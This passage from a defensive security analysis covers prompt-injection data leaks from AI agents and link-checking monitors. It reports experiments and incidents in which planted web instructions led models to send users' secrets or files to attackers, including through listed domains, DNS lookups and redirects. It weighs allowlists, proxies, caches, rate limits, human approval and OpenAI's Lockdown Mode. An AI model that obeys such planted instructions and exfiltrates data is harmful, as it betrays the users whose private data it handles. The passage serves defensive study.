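| All of the above | 0% |

The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. Even with the stricter version, which prohibited following instructions from web pages, the model followed them in 20 of 30 runs. With the labels added, it did so in 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, likewise cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, though it covers test environments, not products in use.

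With the allowlist, the model tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, and the software refused every request. Thirty runs are too few to rule out occasional failures, since even with a true leak rate of 9.5%, about one such series in 20 would show no leak. But chance matters less here than the choice of test domain, because an allowlist compares each domain with the same list every time. The attacker's domain was not on the four-entry list, so the test doesn't show what happens when an attacker can use a listed site. *Silent Egress* acknowledges that attackers may get around a list through compromised sites or redirects on trusted ones.

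The "redirect detection" blocked numeric addresses, certain top-level domains and paths containing suspicious words. It did not examine redirects, so its perfect score is not evidence that checking redirects works. The paper's sample attack address contains one of the suspicious words, which probably explains the score.

The results for the two filters that search for secrets are hard to interpret. The model tried to send data in only 7 of 30 runs with the word filter and in none with the filter for random-looking text. A filter that acts after the model has written an address shouldn't change how often the model tries. *Silent Egress* suggests that the model sometimes disguised the secret, but a disguised secret should have got past the word filter, and no data got out in any of those runs.

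The researchers say they deliberately favoured the attacker. They placed the secret directly in the text the model read, gave the model minimal standing instructions and did not clean the web page. They argue that stronger models could be at greater risk because they follow instructions more reliably. But Willison reports a later test, which Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts with planted instructions succeeded against three newer Claude models. Those models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with an automatic check on their actions. Willison would like more independent confirmation. Even so, the 88% figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate for current products.

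### What carries over to a monitor

The experiment tested an agent's web requests, not a monitor's. The allowlist result applies best to monitors, because a network rule can block a request no matter which program makes it. Better prompts may lead the model to write fewer harmful links, but they don't stop a monitor from opening or looking up those that remain.

The leak rate for these attacks doesn't apply directly to link checkers, because a checker can leak data only if the model puts the link in text the checker scans. In most of the successful attacks, the data left only through a tool call and the final answer was harmless. A guardrail that tests links in answers would probably have found no links to test, so it wouldn't have caught the leak or caused one. A guardrail that opened the links in tool calls would itself have sent the secret to the attacker's address.

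The researchers did not test DNS leaks, so an allowlist that applies only to web requests could show no leaks in their experiment and still let a secret out through a DNS lookup.

### Listed domains that outsiders can use

OWASP (2024) recommends checking the target of any necessary outgoing request against an allowlist. Deciding what belongs on the list is difficult. In November 2025, PromptArmor showed that planted instructions could make Google's coding tool Antigravity send out a user's login keys. According to Willison, Antigravity's browser was limited to an allowlist, but the default list included a site where anyone can log incoming requests. Google listed such data leaks as a known issue that it was working to fix.

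Data can leak through an allowed domain if an attacker has an account there. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, limited outgoing traffic to certain domains, including Anthropic's own service for developers. In January 2026, PromptArmor got Cowork to upload a user's files to that service under an attacker's account, where the attacker could collect them.

A guardrail that only sends HEAD or GET requests, without an account key, could not have made that upload. It could still have leaked data through the logging site on Antigravity's list, because an ordinary GET request is enough for that. Restricting the type of request is therefore useful, but it doesn't make a badly chosen domain safe. OpenAI lets developers set this restriction for its coding assistant Codex, alongside a domain allowlist.

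Lists also go out of date. In 2025, researchers found that a content security policy for Salesforce's AI agent still allowed an expired domain. They registered the domain and received customer data. Salesforce corrected the policy and stopped its agent from producing links to untrusted domains. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that an incomplete or outdated list can give an agent access it should not have, and that checking permissions only at startup can leave an old approval in force.

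The parcel company therefore needs to check who can read the requests each listed site receives. If it lists a shop's domain, the shop's owner may be able to read them, so the monitor should accept only the exact link the customer supplied, as under the strictest origin rules.

### Sending every request through one proxy

An allowlist protects only the connections that go through it. A company can set its firewall so that the model's tools and the monitor can connect to outside servers only through one proxy, which applies the same rules to both. The monitor then has no access that the model lacks, which makes the sixth premise false. This is how Hardy's reasoning about the confused deputy would apply to a network.

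An ordinary proxy can read the host name of an HTTPS request but not the path, so it can enforce a list of domains but not a list of exact addresses. To match exact addresses, the company must either let the proxy decrypt the traffic or have the guardrail check the full address before sending the request.

The proxy can also take over DNS lookups. The monitor gives it the host name, and the proxy looks up the name only if it is on the list. The monitor's machine then doesn't need to resolve outside names, so the operator can limit its resolver to the few names it still needs, much as AWS did when it closed the leak in AgentCore.

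Redirects need to be limited too. OWASP advises developers to disable them, which is safest but stops the monitor from reading any page that has moved. Developers can instead allow redirects but check each new address before it is followed. A proxy does part of this automatically, because each redirect reaches it as a new request. It blocks redirects from a listed site to an unlisted one, but it can't undo the release of any data the listed site has already received.

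A guardrail that tests for broken links, such as URLReachability, may treat a connection refused by a proxy as a dead page. If the proxy allows only listed sites, the guardrail would then flag every working link to an unlisted site, and an operator might loosen the list to stop the false alarms. When the proxy refuses a connection, the guardrail should report that it did not test the link.

A single proxy also makes leaks easier to investigate. OWASP recommends that firewalls log both accepted and blocked traffic, and Turner reports that the NCSC wants operators to be able to analyse proxy logs in near real time. These logs show the company which sites its monitor contacted. Without them, it might learn this only from the outsider. If the logs include full addresses, they may also contain customers' data and need the same protection as other private records.

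The NCSC also encourages operators to make their agents' traffic easy to identify, for example by using IP addresses that other people can trace. This helps site owners who receive unwanted requests. But a site can then more easily show a monitor a harmless page, which is another reason to have the monitor and the assistant read the same copy.

### Stored copies and rate limits

A stored copy prevents a leak only if the request for the page never leaves the company or its supplier. Many caches fetch a page the first time someone asks for it and keep it for later requests. A link that contains a customer's home address will almost certainly be new, so such a cache would send the address to the stranger's server. To prevent this, the cache has to refuse requests for pages it hasn't stored, and something other than the model's answers has to determine which pages it collects. OpenAI's public-index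 rule also depends on keeping the crawler separate from users' conversations.

An ordinary cache still stops repeat visits from carrying a signal, and limiting the number of checks also reduces how much can leak. With 1,024 listed addresses and at most three checks per conversation, each conversation can leak at most 30 bits, ignoring timing. Leaking a 512-bit key would therefore take at least 18 conversations.

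When a tool can open freely written addresses, limiting the number of requests mainly makes it harder to split a secret into pieces small enough to escape a filter. *Silent Egress* recommends a limit for each session, along with a check for patterns across several requests. An operator should also count retries and redirects towards the limit, since each one sends another request.

### Asking a person about unknown addresses

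The NCSC suggests a proxy that automatically allows common sites on an allowlist and requires human approval for the rest. This removes the third premise, provided that approval comes before the DNS lookup. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says the system's designers or operators, not the AI agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

But people approve requests they should refuse. Willison describes a study in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding tool. Partway through each session, one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic reports that its automatic check would have blocked 89% of those actions. Anthropic was promoting that check, and the testers were judging commands, not links, but the study is still a strong warning against relying on a confirmation box.

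Links may be harder to judge than commands, because a person can't recognise a disguised secret or tell when the choice between two ordinary pages conveys information. The parcel company could ask its staff about the occasional unknown shop, but nobody would be there to approve links for customers using its chatbot late at night, so refusing unknown addresses is more practical for the chatbot.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

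OpenAI's Lockdown Mode relies much less on the user's judgement. According to the setting's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, users can't approve network access for code that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor. The mode also stops ChatGPT from downloading files for data analysis, though users can still upload their own.

OpenAI introduced the mode for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. Web browsing uses stored pages, so that "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network". The fourth premise therefore no longer holds for browsing, because a stranger's server receives nothing. OpenAI turned off some other features completely because it could not give strong guarantees about them.

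Planted instructions can still reach the model in this mode, through a stored page or an uploaded file, and make an answer wrong. OpenAI aims only to prevent the last step, in which data leaves, and does not guarantee that it will succeed. It warns that data may still get out through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.

Apps are the largest exception for companies. In company-managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn off every app, and administrators choose which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them not to enable an action that changes something unless they can confirm that an attacker would not see the effect. This advice applies the fourth premise to any action, not just web requests.

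OpenAI considers reading from a trusted app less risky because reading doesn't change anything in the app. That reasoning doesn't apply to opening a stranger's link, because the stranger's server logs the request. An administrator who adds a link-checking app should therefore treat each check as an action visible to outsiders.

The mode also does not affect network access in OpenAI's Codex, and people with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat. It would not control a separate guardrail that a company runs on ChatGPT's answers. If that guardrail opened links in those answers, its requests would leave from the company's network, and the company would need its own allowlist and proxy to limit them.
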